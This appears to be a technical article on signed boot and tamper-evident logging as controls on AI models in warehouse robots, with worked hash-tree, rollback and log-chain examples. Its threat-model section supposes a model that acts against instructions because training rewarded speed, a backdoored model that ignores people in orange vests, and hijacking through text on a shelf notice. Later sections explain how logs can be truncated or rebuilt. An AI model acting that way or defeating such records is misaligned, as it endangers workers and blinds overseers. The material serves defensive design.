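# Signed boot images and tamper-evident audit logs as controls on AI in safety-critical hardware

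## The machine, its software and the people who might tamper with it

Signed boot and tamper-evident logging are security techniques for machines that depend on software. With signed boot, also sold as secure boot or verified boot, a device checks a digital signature on each stage of its start-up software before running that stage. A tamper-evident log records a machine's actions in a way that lets a later reader detect changes to the record. Robots, vehicles, medical devices and industrial machines increasingly run AI models, and a wrong output from a model can make a machine hit someone. Signed boot limits what software such a machine will start, and the log helps people find out afterwards what the machine did.

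### The robot

The example in this section is a warehouse robot, a low wheeled vehicle that carries bins between shelves and packing stations while people work in the same aisles. Amazon's Proteus, which Fortune (2025) compared to an oversized Roomba, is a real robot of this kind and can work alongside employees. The example robot steers by a vision and planning model of 8 GiB, about 8.6 billion bytes. The model takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's current state, and outputs a short sequence of movements at a time. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models, recommends this design over outputting single steps.

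At two bytes per number, 8 GiB holds about 4.3 billion weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds to an input. That is a plausible size for a robot model, since *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) puts OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, at roughly 14 GB. In the tests in *vla.cpp* (2026), five of seven robot models loaded on a small computer with 8 GB of memory, so the example robot needs a computer with somewhat more. Such models must run locally rather than on a distant server because of strict limits on delay, according to *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026). The weights are therefore stored on a chip in the robot, which anyone with a screwdriver and about fifteen undisturbed minutes can reach.

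Firmware is software that controls the hardware at a low level. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it stays in memory when the power goes off. The boot image is the package of software that the robot loads when it starts, and here it includes the model's weights. The harness is the ordinary program that runs the model. It passes the model its inputs and turns the outputs into commands for the actuators, which are the motors, the brakes and the lift. The harness usually writes the log as well, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes both roles in its definition of the term. A separate safety controller, a small computer that does not run the model, can cut the power to the motors at any moment.

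The harness writes ten log entries a second, or 864,000 in a day of continuous work. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, measured about 634 bytes per record in a prototype event log for robots. At that size, the example robot produces around 550 MB a day, which is far more than a person can read but small enough to store easily.

A fault in this machine can injure people because it is heavy and shares the floor with them. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims that involved robots. Objects or equipment struck the worker in 301 of them and caught or squeezed the worker in 144. Only 64 claims involved mobile robots. In one of these, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over his hand. The same accident could easily have happened with the example robot. *Robot-related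 injuries in the workplace* (2024) counts 77 severe accidents between 2015 and 2022 in reports to OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety. Mobile robots caused 23 of these, which mostly resulted in fractures to the legs and feet.

The accident figures establish that robots harm people through motion and contact. Whoever controls the software that commands the motors controls that motion, except where the safety controller interrupts it. The figures are not evidence about tampering, or even about AI. Suresh and colleagues classified each robot by whether it was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, with no category for software faults, and most of the machines were fixed arms. Robots also take dangerous work away from people. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its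 traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Both controls rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which NIST's glossary entry *hash function* likens to a fingerprint of the file. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that the widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one byte or many gigabytes. The robot's 8 GiB of weights therefore have a 32-byte hash, and changing a single bit in one weight produces a very different hash.

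NIST requires a hash function to be one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, and collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. These properties let a 32-byte hash stand in for 8 GiB of data. An attacker who wants to replace the robot's weights undetected cannot in practice find different weights that match the old hash.

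But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the weights and the expected hash stored on the robot can make the comparison succeed. A digital signature deals with this by using two mathematically related keys. The signer, usually the manufacturer, uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash of the boot image. The robot uses the matching public key to check the signature. The methods approved in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* are designed so that a person without the private key cannot produce a valid signature on a different message.

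According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified the data since. It gives no assurance of the data's quality. If the manufacturer signs an image whose model mistakes a kneeling person for a box, the signature is still valid.

The public key need not be secret, but it must be protected from replacement. An attacker who can install their own public key in the robot can sign a hostile image with the matching private key, and the check will pass. The documentation of U-Boot, a program that starts up many small devices, advises makers to keep the public key in read-only memory or behind other protection on the chip, and calls the verification "worthless" if the key can change.

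The program that does the checking must also be checked, and so must whatever checks that program. This chain of checks starts at the root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code that every later check relies on. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." AKIT's *root of trust*, in an Estonian glossary of security terms, quotes an international standard under which the component must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. The robot cannot test its root of trust, so its reliability is an assumption built into the chip, though the maker can give good reasons for that assumption.

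### Who might be at fault

When the robot does something it should not, or its log is wrong, any of five parties may be at fault, whether through error or malice.

- An outsider on the network never touches the robot. Such a person can send it messages and, with a flaw in the software to exploit, may be able to get inside and change files.
- An outsider holding the device can open the case, read or replace the storage chip, and attach instruments to the circuit board. A thief fits this description, and so does a repair contractor.
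- The operator is the organisation that runs the robot, here the warehouse company. It usually holds the logs, and after an injury it may have a reason to want some of them gone.
- The signer holds the private key and can therefore put anything at all into an image that the robot will run. Anyone who steals the key gains the same power.
- The model chooses the robot's movements, and may choose badly even when every person involved has behaved well.

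The operator belongs on this list too, but is easy to overlook because most security work exists to protect the operator from somebody else. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, reports that in its current release the audit log and the program that verifies it are under the same administrative control. Whoever has that control can cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes. A warehouse company that stores the robot's log and also runs the checking program could do the same.

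The model needs dividing further, because people use the phrase "compromised model" for at least four different situations.

One way to tamper with a robot is to alter its model's weights after release. For example, an intruder could replace the weights file on the storage chip, so that the robot runs a model the manufacturer never shipped.

The fault may instead predate the release. A model might learn from its training data to disregard people in orange vests, either because the data was assembled carelessly or because somebody planted the examples. If the manufacturer signs the model without noticing, every robot in the fleet has the fault from its first day.

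Someone can also feed the model hostile input while its weights are intact. For example, the model might treat the words on a notice taped to a shelf as an order. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses "safety-compliant mission hijacking" of robots controlled by language models. Such an attack could send the warehouse robot to the wrong loading door with a bin of medicines. The robot would stay within the speed limit and keep a proper distance from everyone, so nothing would trigger the safety controller to cut the power.

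Finally, a model may act against its instructions with no tampering and no hostile input. For example, a model instructed to wait at a crossing until the aisle is clear may set off early because its training rewarded quick deliveries. This is hard to separate from a trained-in fault, since everything a model does comes from its training somehow. The separate category is still useful because an investigator who suspects planted examples can look for them and for the person who planted them, but here there may be neither.

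Altered weights differ from the file the manufacturer signed. In the other three situations the robot is running that exact file, so comparing hashes reveals no difference.

### Unchanged, complete and true

If the robot breaks a worker's foot, an investigator who receives the robot and its log will want to know whether the software is unchanged, whether the records are unchanged, whether the records are complete, and whether they are true. Each of these can hold while the others fail, but sales language tends to use words like "integrity" or "trusted" for all four.

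The software is unchanged if the robot loaded the same bytes that the signer signed, but that does not show whether the model was fit to drive near people.

Integrity, in the strict sense, means only that the log entries someone reads today are the ones the harness wrote. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) includes a small test of integrity on software that learns by trial and error. The experimenters copied a log of 100,000 decisions, altered one field in the first record, and left the hashes unchanged. The checker rejected the copy at step 1. The paper also warns that intact hashes certify only the files and do not support any claim about how well the decision-making software performs.

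A log is complete if it contains every event it should. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the concept from financial auditing and illustrates it with an invented case. An AI agent that sends documents for a firm keeps a signed log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The log passes verification and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four from the same account. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a path it did not log, or a person may have used the account. The intact hashes do not show which of these happened. Designers do not always aim for completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists it as a non-goal, since the recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do.

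The robot's harness writes ten log entries a second, so if it stops for three seconds, the investigator can count thirty missing entries. Counting won't help her if the harness keeps writing at that rate but leaves out the fact that the camera had picked up a person.

An entry can be false even if it is in its proper place and unchanged since the harness wrote it. "Aisle clear" may be false because the lens was dirty or because somebody programmed the harness to write it. Dai and colleagues use the word "seal" for a hash chain or signature that a harness computes over its own record, and point out that a seal shows only that the record has not changed since the harness wrote it. They name three ways a record can be wrong: omission, rewriting and fabrication. Omitting an event at the time of writing makes the record incomplete, and inventing one makes it false. The effect of rewriting depends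 on when it happens. If the company changes the robot's recorded speed a week after the accident, the record loses its integrity, and a seal may reveal the change. If the harness records the wrong speed in the first place, the record is false but still matches its seal.

This is why Zhao insists that anyone who makes a claim about an AI agent should say who writes the records behind it. In the example, the harness writes all of them. If the safety controller kept its own count of the times it cut the power, the investigator could compare that count with the harness's records.

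Claims that a log is "tamper-proof" warrant distrust. Zhao includes "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and says an auditor cannot prove that a log is tamper-proof. Li more modestly describes his robot log as "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof", which means that somebody can detect a change afterwards but the log does not prevent it. Even detection can fail, because an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside copy of its hashes can compute a new, consistent log. The investigator therefore needs an anchor, a copy of the log's latest hash and entry count held by someone whom the attacker cannot force or trick into changing it.

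There are eight possible culprits for the broken foot or the false log, counting the model four times, once for each way it can be compromised. A control may prevent a culprit's tampering, only make it discoverable later, or miss it entirely. Which of these does signed boot do for each culprit, and which does the log do?

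## How signed boot works and what it proves

When someone switches on the warehouse robot, its computer runs a series of programs, each of which loads the next. With signed boot, each program also checks the next one before handing over to it. The first program needs special treatment because no earlier program can check it. So do the 8 GiB of weights loaded at the end, because they take far longer to check than a small program does.

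### From read-only memory to the kernel

Arm, which designs the processors in most phones and many cars, publishes a worked example of such a start-up for vehicle computers. Arm's *Overview* pairs a fast main processor with a Safety Island, a separate group of processor cores for safety monitoring and time-critical work. The robot's safety controller has a similar job. A third component, the Runtime Security Engine, starts before the other two. Arm's *Boot process* gives the order of events:

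1. The security engine runs code from read-only memory. This code fetches a second program from one-time programmable memory, where each bit can change only once, like a blown fuse. It hashes the program and compares the result with a hash in the same memory.
2. The second program copies a bootloader from ordinary flash storage, decrypts it and validates it.
3. The bootloader decrypts and authenticates the Safety Island's software and switches the island on. It then loads and checks the first program for the main processor.
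4. That program loads more firmware, ending with U-Boot.
5. U-Boot checks the signatures on a small boot manager and on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The bootloader in step 3 needs the signer's public key, which is in flash storage, where an attacker could replace it. The bootloader therefore hashes the key and uses it only if the result matches the hash of the signer's key in the one-time memory, which nobody can alter after the computer's first start. Storing a hash there instead of the whole key also saves space, since a 3,072-bit RSA key takes up 384 bytes and its hash only 32.

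Whoever controls the robot at its first start chooses the key it will accept from then on. Arm supplies a test key pair for development and warns manufacturers never to ship products that use it, because anyone can download the private key.

The permanence has another drawback. *Post-Quantum Firmware Integrity Verification for Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (Biondo, 2024) explains that a large quantum computer could break the RSA signatures that the chip's signed boot relies on, and proposes a method built from hash functions instead. A robot sold today might still be in use when such computers exist, and the code in its read-only memory can't be updated.

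### Sealing the file system

The checks that Arm documents end at the kernel. Arm enables the checks in step 5 only in configurations without virtual machines. The harness and the weights are in the file system, which the kernel opens later, so an attacker could take over the robot's movements by replacing the weights without changing the kernel. Red Hat's In-Vehicle Operating System, a version of Linux for cars, closes this gap with a sealed image.

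Red Hat's build process uses a fresh key pair for each image. The public key goes into the initramfs, a small temporary file system that loads with the kernel. The signer then signs the kernel and the initramfs with the main private key, which is normally kept on dedicated offline hardware that only a few people can use. Next, the build tools compute the hash of the whole file system and sign it with the image's own private key. The hash has to come last because the image contains a copy of the signed initramfs, so signing the initramfs changes the hash. Red Hat tells builders to delete the image's private key afterwards so that nobody can sign a different file system that the same initramfs would accept.

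When the robot starts, the firmware checks the main signature, and the initramfs uses the enclosed public key to check the file system's hash. CentOS's *Secure boot signing* explains that this makes the file system as trustworthy as the initramfs. CentOS's *Tamperproof OS* calls the combination "tamperproof", which is too strong because someone who has opened the robot's case can still write anything to the storage chip, although the kernel will not use it.

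### A hash tree for 8 GiB of weights

If the weights had a single hash, the robot would have to read all 8 GiB before using any of them. Linux avoids this with a hash tree, which lets the kernel check a small piece of data without reading the rest. *dm-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a widely used version.

The builder first cuts the weights into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). This gives 8,589,934,592 / 4,096 = 2,097,152 blocks, and each one gets a 32-byte SHA-256 hash. A 4 KiB block can hold 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. The builder packs the hashes into such blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats until only one block remains.

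| Level | Weights covered by each hash | Number of hashes | Blocks needed to store them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 KiB | 2,097,152 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 512 KiB | 16,384 | 128 |
| 3 | 64 MiB | 128 | 1 |

The hash of the single block at level 3 is the root hash, and it depends on every bit of the weights. The tree takes 16,513 blocks, or about 64.5 MiB, which adds 0.8% to the storage the weights need. Android's guide for device makers, *Implement dm-verity*, says trees are often smaller than 30 MB, but few phones have a file system as large as this model.

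To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry at level 1. It then hashes the level-1 block containing that entry and compares the result with the entry at level 2, and so on up to the root. For this model, the kernel hashes four 4 KiB blocks in total. Adding another level to the tree would require a fifth hash and allow for up to 128 times as many weights. An intruder who alters a single weight must also alter a hash at every level, and ends up with a different root hash. The genuine root hash is in the signed part of the image, so the intruder would need the private key to replace it.

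The kernel makes these checks when a program reads a block from storage. Linux also has a setting that checks each data block only the first time it is read, which saves work on slow computers. According to the kernel documentation, this setting detects changes made while the device is off but not changes made while it is running.

The tree saves less time for a model than for an ordinary file system. An operating system may never open most of its files, but the harness has to load all the weights before the robot's first movement, so the kernel checks all two million blocks. The robot still avoids a separate pass over the data, and according to Android, the hashing adds little to the reading time.

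Once the weights are in working memory, the model runs from that copy, so the kernel doesn't need to read the file again. If the robot works for two weeks without a restart, the last check on its weights is two weeks old.

### Weights outside the signed image

Makers may have good reasons to leave the weights out of the image. They may want to retrain the model every month without changing anything else, or they may get the model from another company. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it.

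Suppose the robot downloads its model weights to a writable part of the storage chip. Signed boot still checks the kernel and the harness, but not the weights file. An intruder can therefore replace the file, and the robot will start normally and drive with the intruder's model.

A separate signature on the model can close this gap. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures. The model's publisher lists each of the model's files with its hash, then signs the list. The list can cover configuration files as well as weights. If a robot's configuration file sets the scale for converting the model's outputs into metres per second, an attacker could double the robot's speed by editing that file, without changing the weights.

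PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes an early version of the software that first verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. On the robot, this program must be part of the signed image, or an intruder could replace it with one that approves everything. It should also pass the harness the same bytes that it checked. If the harness reads the file again after the check, an intruder who is already inside the system can swap the file in between.

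The publisher's private key remains a weak point, since an employee with access to it could sign a model that the company never approved. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes replacing long-lived keys with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, and recording each signature in a transparency log. Sigstore presents this as a defence against rogue insiders, but it depends on someone at the company watching the log for unplanned signatures. Robots may already be running an unapproved model by the time that person notices its signature.

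For the example robot, including the weights in the sealed image is the safer choice. It fixes which harness runs with which model, so the robot can't end up with a combination that nobody tested. Updates need not all be enormous, because the system that CentOS documents stores identical files only once and can work out the differences between images.

### Old versions, spare slots and withdrawn keys

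A signature remains valid after the signer discovers a flaw in the software. Android's documentation describes how an attacker who has broken into a running device, but would lose access at the next restart, can exploit this by installing an older signed version with a known flaw. The device accepts the old version when it restarts, and the attacker uses the flaw to gain permanent access.

Version counters prevent this. The signer gives each image a rollback index *r* and raises it whenever an update fixes a security flaw. The robot stores the index *s* of the newest version it has accepted, and starts an image only if *r* ≥ *s*. If an image has several separately numbered parts, every part must pass this test. The stored index also needs protection, because an attacker who could reset it to zero could install any earlier version. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes an option that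 keeps the index in a partition of the storage chip that accepts only authenticated writes.

The counter complicates recovery from a bad update. Vehicles and phones often have two slots, A and B, each with room for a complete image. Red Hat's system writes an update to the inactive slot and then tries to start from it. If several attempts fail, the firmware automatically returns to the old slot.

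Suppose slot A holds version 7 and the robot installs version 8 in slot B. If the robot raised *s* to 8 before trying version 8, and version 8 crashed, it would reject version 7 and have nothing left to run. Android therefore recommends raising *s* only after the new version has started successfully. From then on the robot rejects version 7, so slot A is useless as a spare until another update fills it. For systems that need to return to older versions, Android also describes keeping *s* low enough for both slots to start. The robot then always has a spare, but an attacker can still use the flaws in it.

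Neither policy makes anyone install updates. The number rises only when the robot starts a newer version, so a warehouse company that never installs version 8 can run version 7 for years without failing a check.

Withdrawing a key works in a similar way. Arm's stack includes one list of signatures that U-Boot accepts and another of signatures that it refuses. U-Boot refuses any signature that is on both. Android also lets the main signer delegate one partition to another party's key, which would suit a robot maker whose model comes from a separate team. To withdraw the delegated key, the main signer issues new signed metadata that names a different one. Without a version counter, an attacker could reinstall the old metadata and make the device accept the withdrawn key again.

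The key at the top is harder to deal with because, in Arm's design, its hash is in memory that nobody can update, so the maker cannot replace the key on robots already sold. U-Boot's advice is therefore to use a different key at each stage, which limits the damage when a lower one leaks. Surveys of devices in use show that signing keys do leak.

### Reporting what started

Signed boot makes its decision inside the robot and gives people elsewhere no evidence of it. Measured boot adds a record by having each stage compute the hash of the next, called a measurement, and store it in protected hardware before the next stage runs. Biondo stresses that measured boot, unlike signed boot, records each stage's hash even when start-up goes ahead.

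The usual design keeps the record in a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. It begins at zero, and each measurement updates it by this rule, in which H is a hash function and || means joining two strings end to end:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

After stages with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register contains H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃). Changing any stage or the order of the stages changes the result.

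An attacker who replaces a boot stage cannot hide the change, because the replacement's hash enters the register before its first instruction runs. To return the register to its normal value, the attacker would need an input that, joined to the altered register, hashes to exactly that value. A good hash function makes this infeasible, and only a restart sets the register back to zero. But if an attacker takes over a genuine stage through a flaw in it, the register already contains that stage's genuine hash, and the attacker can report genuine hashes for everything that follows, whatever actually runs.

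Arm's stack gives each of nine boot images a separate slot, which it locks after one use, instead of combining measurements in this way. The record stops at U-Boot and leaves out the kernel and all configuration data. On a robot with this stack, the record would look the same whichever model was running. Measurement is also optional, as Trusted Firmware-A's *RD-Aspen (Zena CSS) Platform* (2025) shows in its build instructions for Arm's start-up code.

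A maker could extend the record to the weights by adding only the 32-byte root hash of the tree, which represents all 8 GiB. Similarly, Android computes one digest over all its signed metadata, which includes the root hashes of the large partitions.

One of the record's two main uses is to control access to secrets. The protected hardware can hold a key and release it only while the register has an expected value, which engineers call sealing the key to a state. The robot might need such a key to log in to the warehouse's traffic system. If somebody starts it with an altered kernel, the register has a different value, so the hardware doesn't release the key and the robot can't log in. Every legitimate update changes the register too, so the maker must ensure that the key is sealed to the new value before the robot restarts, or the robot won't be able to log in.

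The other use is attestation, in which the robot proves its state to a remote computer, called the verifier. The verifier sends a random number it has never used before. The robot's protected hardware signs this number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the register values with those of known good software. Without the random number, an intruder could record a good answer and send it again later.

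The random number proves that the signature is fresh, but the signed measurements were taken at the last boot. If a robot boots properly on Monday and an intruder compromises it on Wednesday, it will still pass the check on Friday unless it has been measured again since the intrusion.

### What a successful start proves

If the robot starts, every stage that ran and every block it has read from the sealed file system came from an image signed with the signer's private key. The image's version was also no lower than the stored number. This conclusion rests on mathematics that nobody has broken, but it holds only if the root of trust works as designed, only authorized people can use the private key, the checking code has no exploitable flaws, and the checks are switched on. Attackers with laboratory equipment can sometimes make a chip skip a check.

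Software that passes the signature check can still have flaws. If the signed harness contains a bug that lets a malformed network message take control of it, every robot in the fleet has the same bug.

Signed boot also does not guarantee that the software in memory stays the same. An outsider who exploits the mistake in the harness can change the weights in working memory without changing the file on the storage chip. Signed boot is still useful because restarting the robot reloads the approved software and removes the intruder's changes. However, the intruder can get back in the same way until the manufacturer fixes the mistake.

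The checks establish which model weights the robot loaded, but not how the model behaves, which has to be determined by other means. Signed boot blocks altered weights if the sealed image includes the weights. It can't detect a fault introduced in training, hostile input or a model that acts against its instructions, and experiments with faulty models show how much harm these problems can do.

An outsider with physical possession of the robot can stop it from starting, but cannot make it run other software without defeating a check. The signer can make the robot run any software by signing it.

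Signed boot may not restrain an operator who can switch the robot into an unlocked mode, which developers use to test their own software. In this mode, an Android device can still boot after failed checks. Switching to it requires someone to be physically present, and the device must then erase its user data and reset its version counters. These requirements protect a phone's owner against a remote attacker or a thief who wants the data, but they do little to restrain a warehouse company whose staff work beside the robot. A manufacturer that wants signed boot to bind the operator has to sell robots without the unlocked mode or keep control of unlocking.

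### When a check fails

Suppose the robot is carrying a full bin down an aisle when the kernel reads a block whose hash does not match. An intruder or a worn storage chip may have caused the mismatch, and the hash alone does not show which. Linux can store error-correcting data to repair accidental damage, and it checks the repaired block against its hash before using it. If the repair fails, the robot needs some other response.

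The simplest response to a failed check is to halt, as in the start-up that Biondo describes, so that the unauthorised program never runs. This is sensible while the robot is at its charging station, where the warehouse loses some work but nobody is hurt. Halting can be dangerous when people are depending on the machine. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a car that needs to stop while its brake controller is restarting, and crashes. Halting also gives an attacker who cannot forge a signature an easy way to disable every robot in a warehouse, by damaging one block on each.

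The machine can recover by restarting from the last good image, which is stored in the other slot, but a restart doesn't help a car in the middle of braking. The version counter may also block the old image. If it doesn't, an attacker can deliberately damage the new image to force the machine back to an old one with a known flaw.

Android's documentation recommends that Android devices restart at the first failed check. If corruption caused the restart, the device then continues with a warning on the screen and returns an error whenever a program tries to read a damaged block, so that people can rescue their data. This would be a poor policy for a robot unless the harness prevents driving after such an error, because a model with missing weights is not the model that was tested. For devices without a screen, Android's guidance is inconsistent. One passage suggests marking the damaged slot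 as unusable and trying the other, while another recommends that mode only for a discontinued product line.

A restricted mode keeps a few essential functions running without the suspect software. Arm's design suits this because the Safety Island is on before the main processor's software loads. In configurations without virtual machines, the main processor can also restart while the Safety Island and the security engine keep working. The example robot's safety controller could brake gently, hold the lift in place and keep the warning lights on while the main computer restarts. A vehicle on a motorway has to steer to the side before it can stop safely, so its restricted mode needs a fairly capable driving program, which may have flaws of its own.

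Time limits make the choice harder in vehicles. The small computers that control functions such as braking have 50 to 100 milliseconds to start, according to earlier work cited by Dafoe and colleagues. They argue that checking a signature over a complete firmware image generally takes too long. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second, a computer could hash about 1% of the robot's weights in 100 milliseconds.

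Engineers have tried moving the check to another time. One method that Dafoe and colleagues review starts the controller first and checks its software in the background, so the controller runs unverified software until the check finishes. Another checks the software when the vehicle shuts down, ready for the next start. This misses any changes made while the vehicle is off, which is when someone with physical access may prefer to tamper with it.

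Dafoe and colleagues' own method checks random samples of the firmware while the vehicle is running. If an attacker has changed a fraction *f* of the blocks, a sample of *c* randomly chosen blocks includes at least one changed block with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᶜ. For the robot's weights, a sample of 1,000 blocks has a probability above 99.99% of revealing a change to 1% of the blocks, but only about 0.05% of revealing a change to a single block. Sampling therefore works well against wholesale replacement but poorly against a small edit, unless the controller repeats it many times.

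When a sample reveals a change, the controller's storage restores the previous good firmware. The hostile program keeps running from working memory until the controller restarts, so a central computer that monitors what the vehicle is doing chooses a safe moment to restart it. Dafoe and colleagues tested this on six Raspberry Pi hobby computers standing in for vehicle controllers. Verifying a 200 KiB sample took 31.6 milliseconds, and restoring the storage took 1.3 seconds. The tests show that the method is fast enough to be practical on small computers, but not that it chooses restarts well in traffic. Dafoe and colleagues call the choice of when to restart an open challenge and leave it to manufacturers.

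The warehouse robot is an easier case, since it can stop almost anywhere without hurting anyone. If a check fails while the robot is moving, the safety controller can stop it and hold it in place while the main computer tries the other slot. If neither slot starts, a small program without the model can release the wheels on request so that staff can push the robot out of the aisle. This program must also be signed. Otherwise, an attacker could damage both main images to make the robot run an unsigned program instead.

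## How tamper-evident logs work and what they prove

A robot that starts with approved software still writes its log to an ordinary file, which anyone with write access can edit. Whether a reader can detect an edit depends largely on who holds the log's keys and the outside copies of its hashes.

### A chain of five entries

Suppose the log of an accident has five entries. Each contains some data and the hash of the entry before it. If dᵢ is the data in entry *i*, the hash of that entry is

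hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || dᵢ)

with a fixed starting value h₀. Measured boot updates its register by the same rule, but a log keeps all the intermediate values.

| Entry | Data | Hash of the entry before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁: bin lifted | h₀ |
| 2 | d₂: aisle clear | h₁ |
| 3 | d₃: speed 1.8 m/s | h₂ |
| 4 | d₄: contact at front bumper | h₃ |
| 5 | d₅: motors off | h₄ |

If someone at the warehouse company changes the speed in entry 3 to 0.8 m/s, that entry no longer hashes to h₃, the value stored in entry 4. A reader who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

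Checking a log's hashes works only if the software always turns the same entry into the same bytes. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, treats this as a security matter, since two programs that write the same event slightly differently will get different hashes. If the log recorded a speed as "1.8" and the checking program wrote it as "1.80", the check would report tampering where there was none. The log's format therefore has to specify details such as the order of the fields and the number of decimal places.

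A plain chain misses two simple kinds of tampering. One is deleting entries from the end. If the employee deletes entries 4 and 5, the record of the contact with the bumper disappears, but the first three entries still link correctly. The shortened log looks the same as one that only ever had three entries because, as *BioFirewall* explains, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

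The employee can also change entry 3, put its new hash into entry 4, and put the new hash of entry 4 into entry 5. Every link then matches again. The calculation requires no secret. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 48 microseconds to encode, hash and link an entry, so at that speed the employee could rebuild a day of the robot's log in about 42 seconds.

### Keys that the harness erases

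A secret key stops the employee from recomputing the chain. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag calculated from a message and a key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one. If the harness adds a MAC to each entry, write access to the file is no longer enough to forge the log. But the harness needs the key in memory to write the next entry, so an intruder who takes over the harness will find the key and can forge every entry back to the first.

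In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the property that a better design needs, which they called forward integrity: a break-in gives the intruder no power over entries from before it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this cheaply by changing the key after each entry. The harness starts with a random key A₁ and sends a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. In a slightly simplified form of their scheme, it then does the following for each entry *i*:

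1. It computes the tag tᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ) and stores it with the entry.
2. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ).
3. It erases Aᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the harness just after it has finished entry 3. She finds three entries, three tags and the key A₄. To change the speed in entry 3, she needs a new tag made with A₃. Since A₄ = H(A₃), getting A₃ would mean running the hash function backwards, which nobody can feasibly do. If she alters entry 3 anyway, its tag will be wrong, and the trusted machine can detect this because it still has A₁, from which it can compute every later key and check every tag.

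She could still delete entry 3 and leave the log at two entries. To make such deletions detectable, the harness ends each log with a closing record and erases the last key. The shortened log has no closing record, and she can't add one in third place without A₃. A missing closing record is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering, because a robot that suddenly loses power won't write one either. To prevent anyone from later deleting the whole log and claiming that it never started, the trusted machine acknowledges receiving A₁, and the harness logs the acknowledgement.

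The scheme does not protect what the harness writes after the break-in. With A₄, the intruder can compute A₅ and all later keys, so she can give valid tags to any entry she likes. If she arrives before the harness has replaced its key, the entry in progress is exposed as well, which for the robot is a tenth of a second of logging. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey repeated the main limitation, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

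Schneier and Kelsey also point out that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a printer. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Forward integrity works well against an outsider who breaks in on Wednesday and wants to hide what happened on Tuesday. It is much weaker against a warehouse company that has controlled the harness since its first day, because the company may have copied A₁ before the harness erased it. The company must not own the trusted machine either. Giving A₁ to the manufacturer creates a different problem. Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, and the manufacturer and the company may blame each other after an accident. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the two abilities with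 public-key cryptography, so an insurer or a court can check the log without being able to write false entries.

### A tree with short proofs

Checking a chain takes a lot of data. Suppose the injured worker's lawyer wants to confirm that entry 3 was in that day's log. She also needs every later entry, up to the latest hash, which could be most of the day's 550 MB. The company may reasonably object to handing over records about the other people in the warehouse.

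A Merkle tree solves this. It is a hash tree like the one for the model's weights, except that it usually joins hashes in pairs instead of in groups of 128, which makes the proofs shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates it with four records. If L₁ to L₄ are the hashes of four log entries, the logging program computes

P = H(L₁ || L₂), Q = H(L₃ || L₄), R = H(P || Q)

and signs the root R. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the lawyer the entry itself, L₄ and P. She hashes the entry to get L₃, then computes Q and R. If her R equals the signed one, the entry was in the log that the company signed. She learns nothing about the other entries except two hashes.

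Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. The robot logs 864,000 entries a day, which is fewer than 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so a proof takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, a chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event is present, while the paper's tree needs 3 KB.

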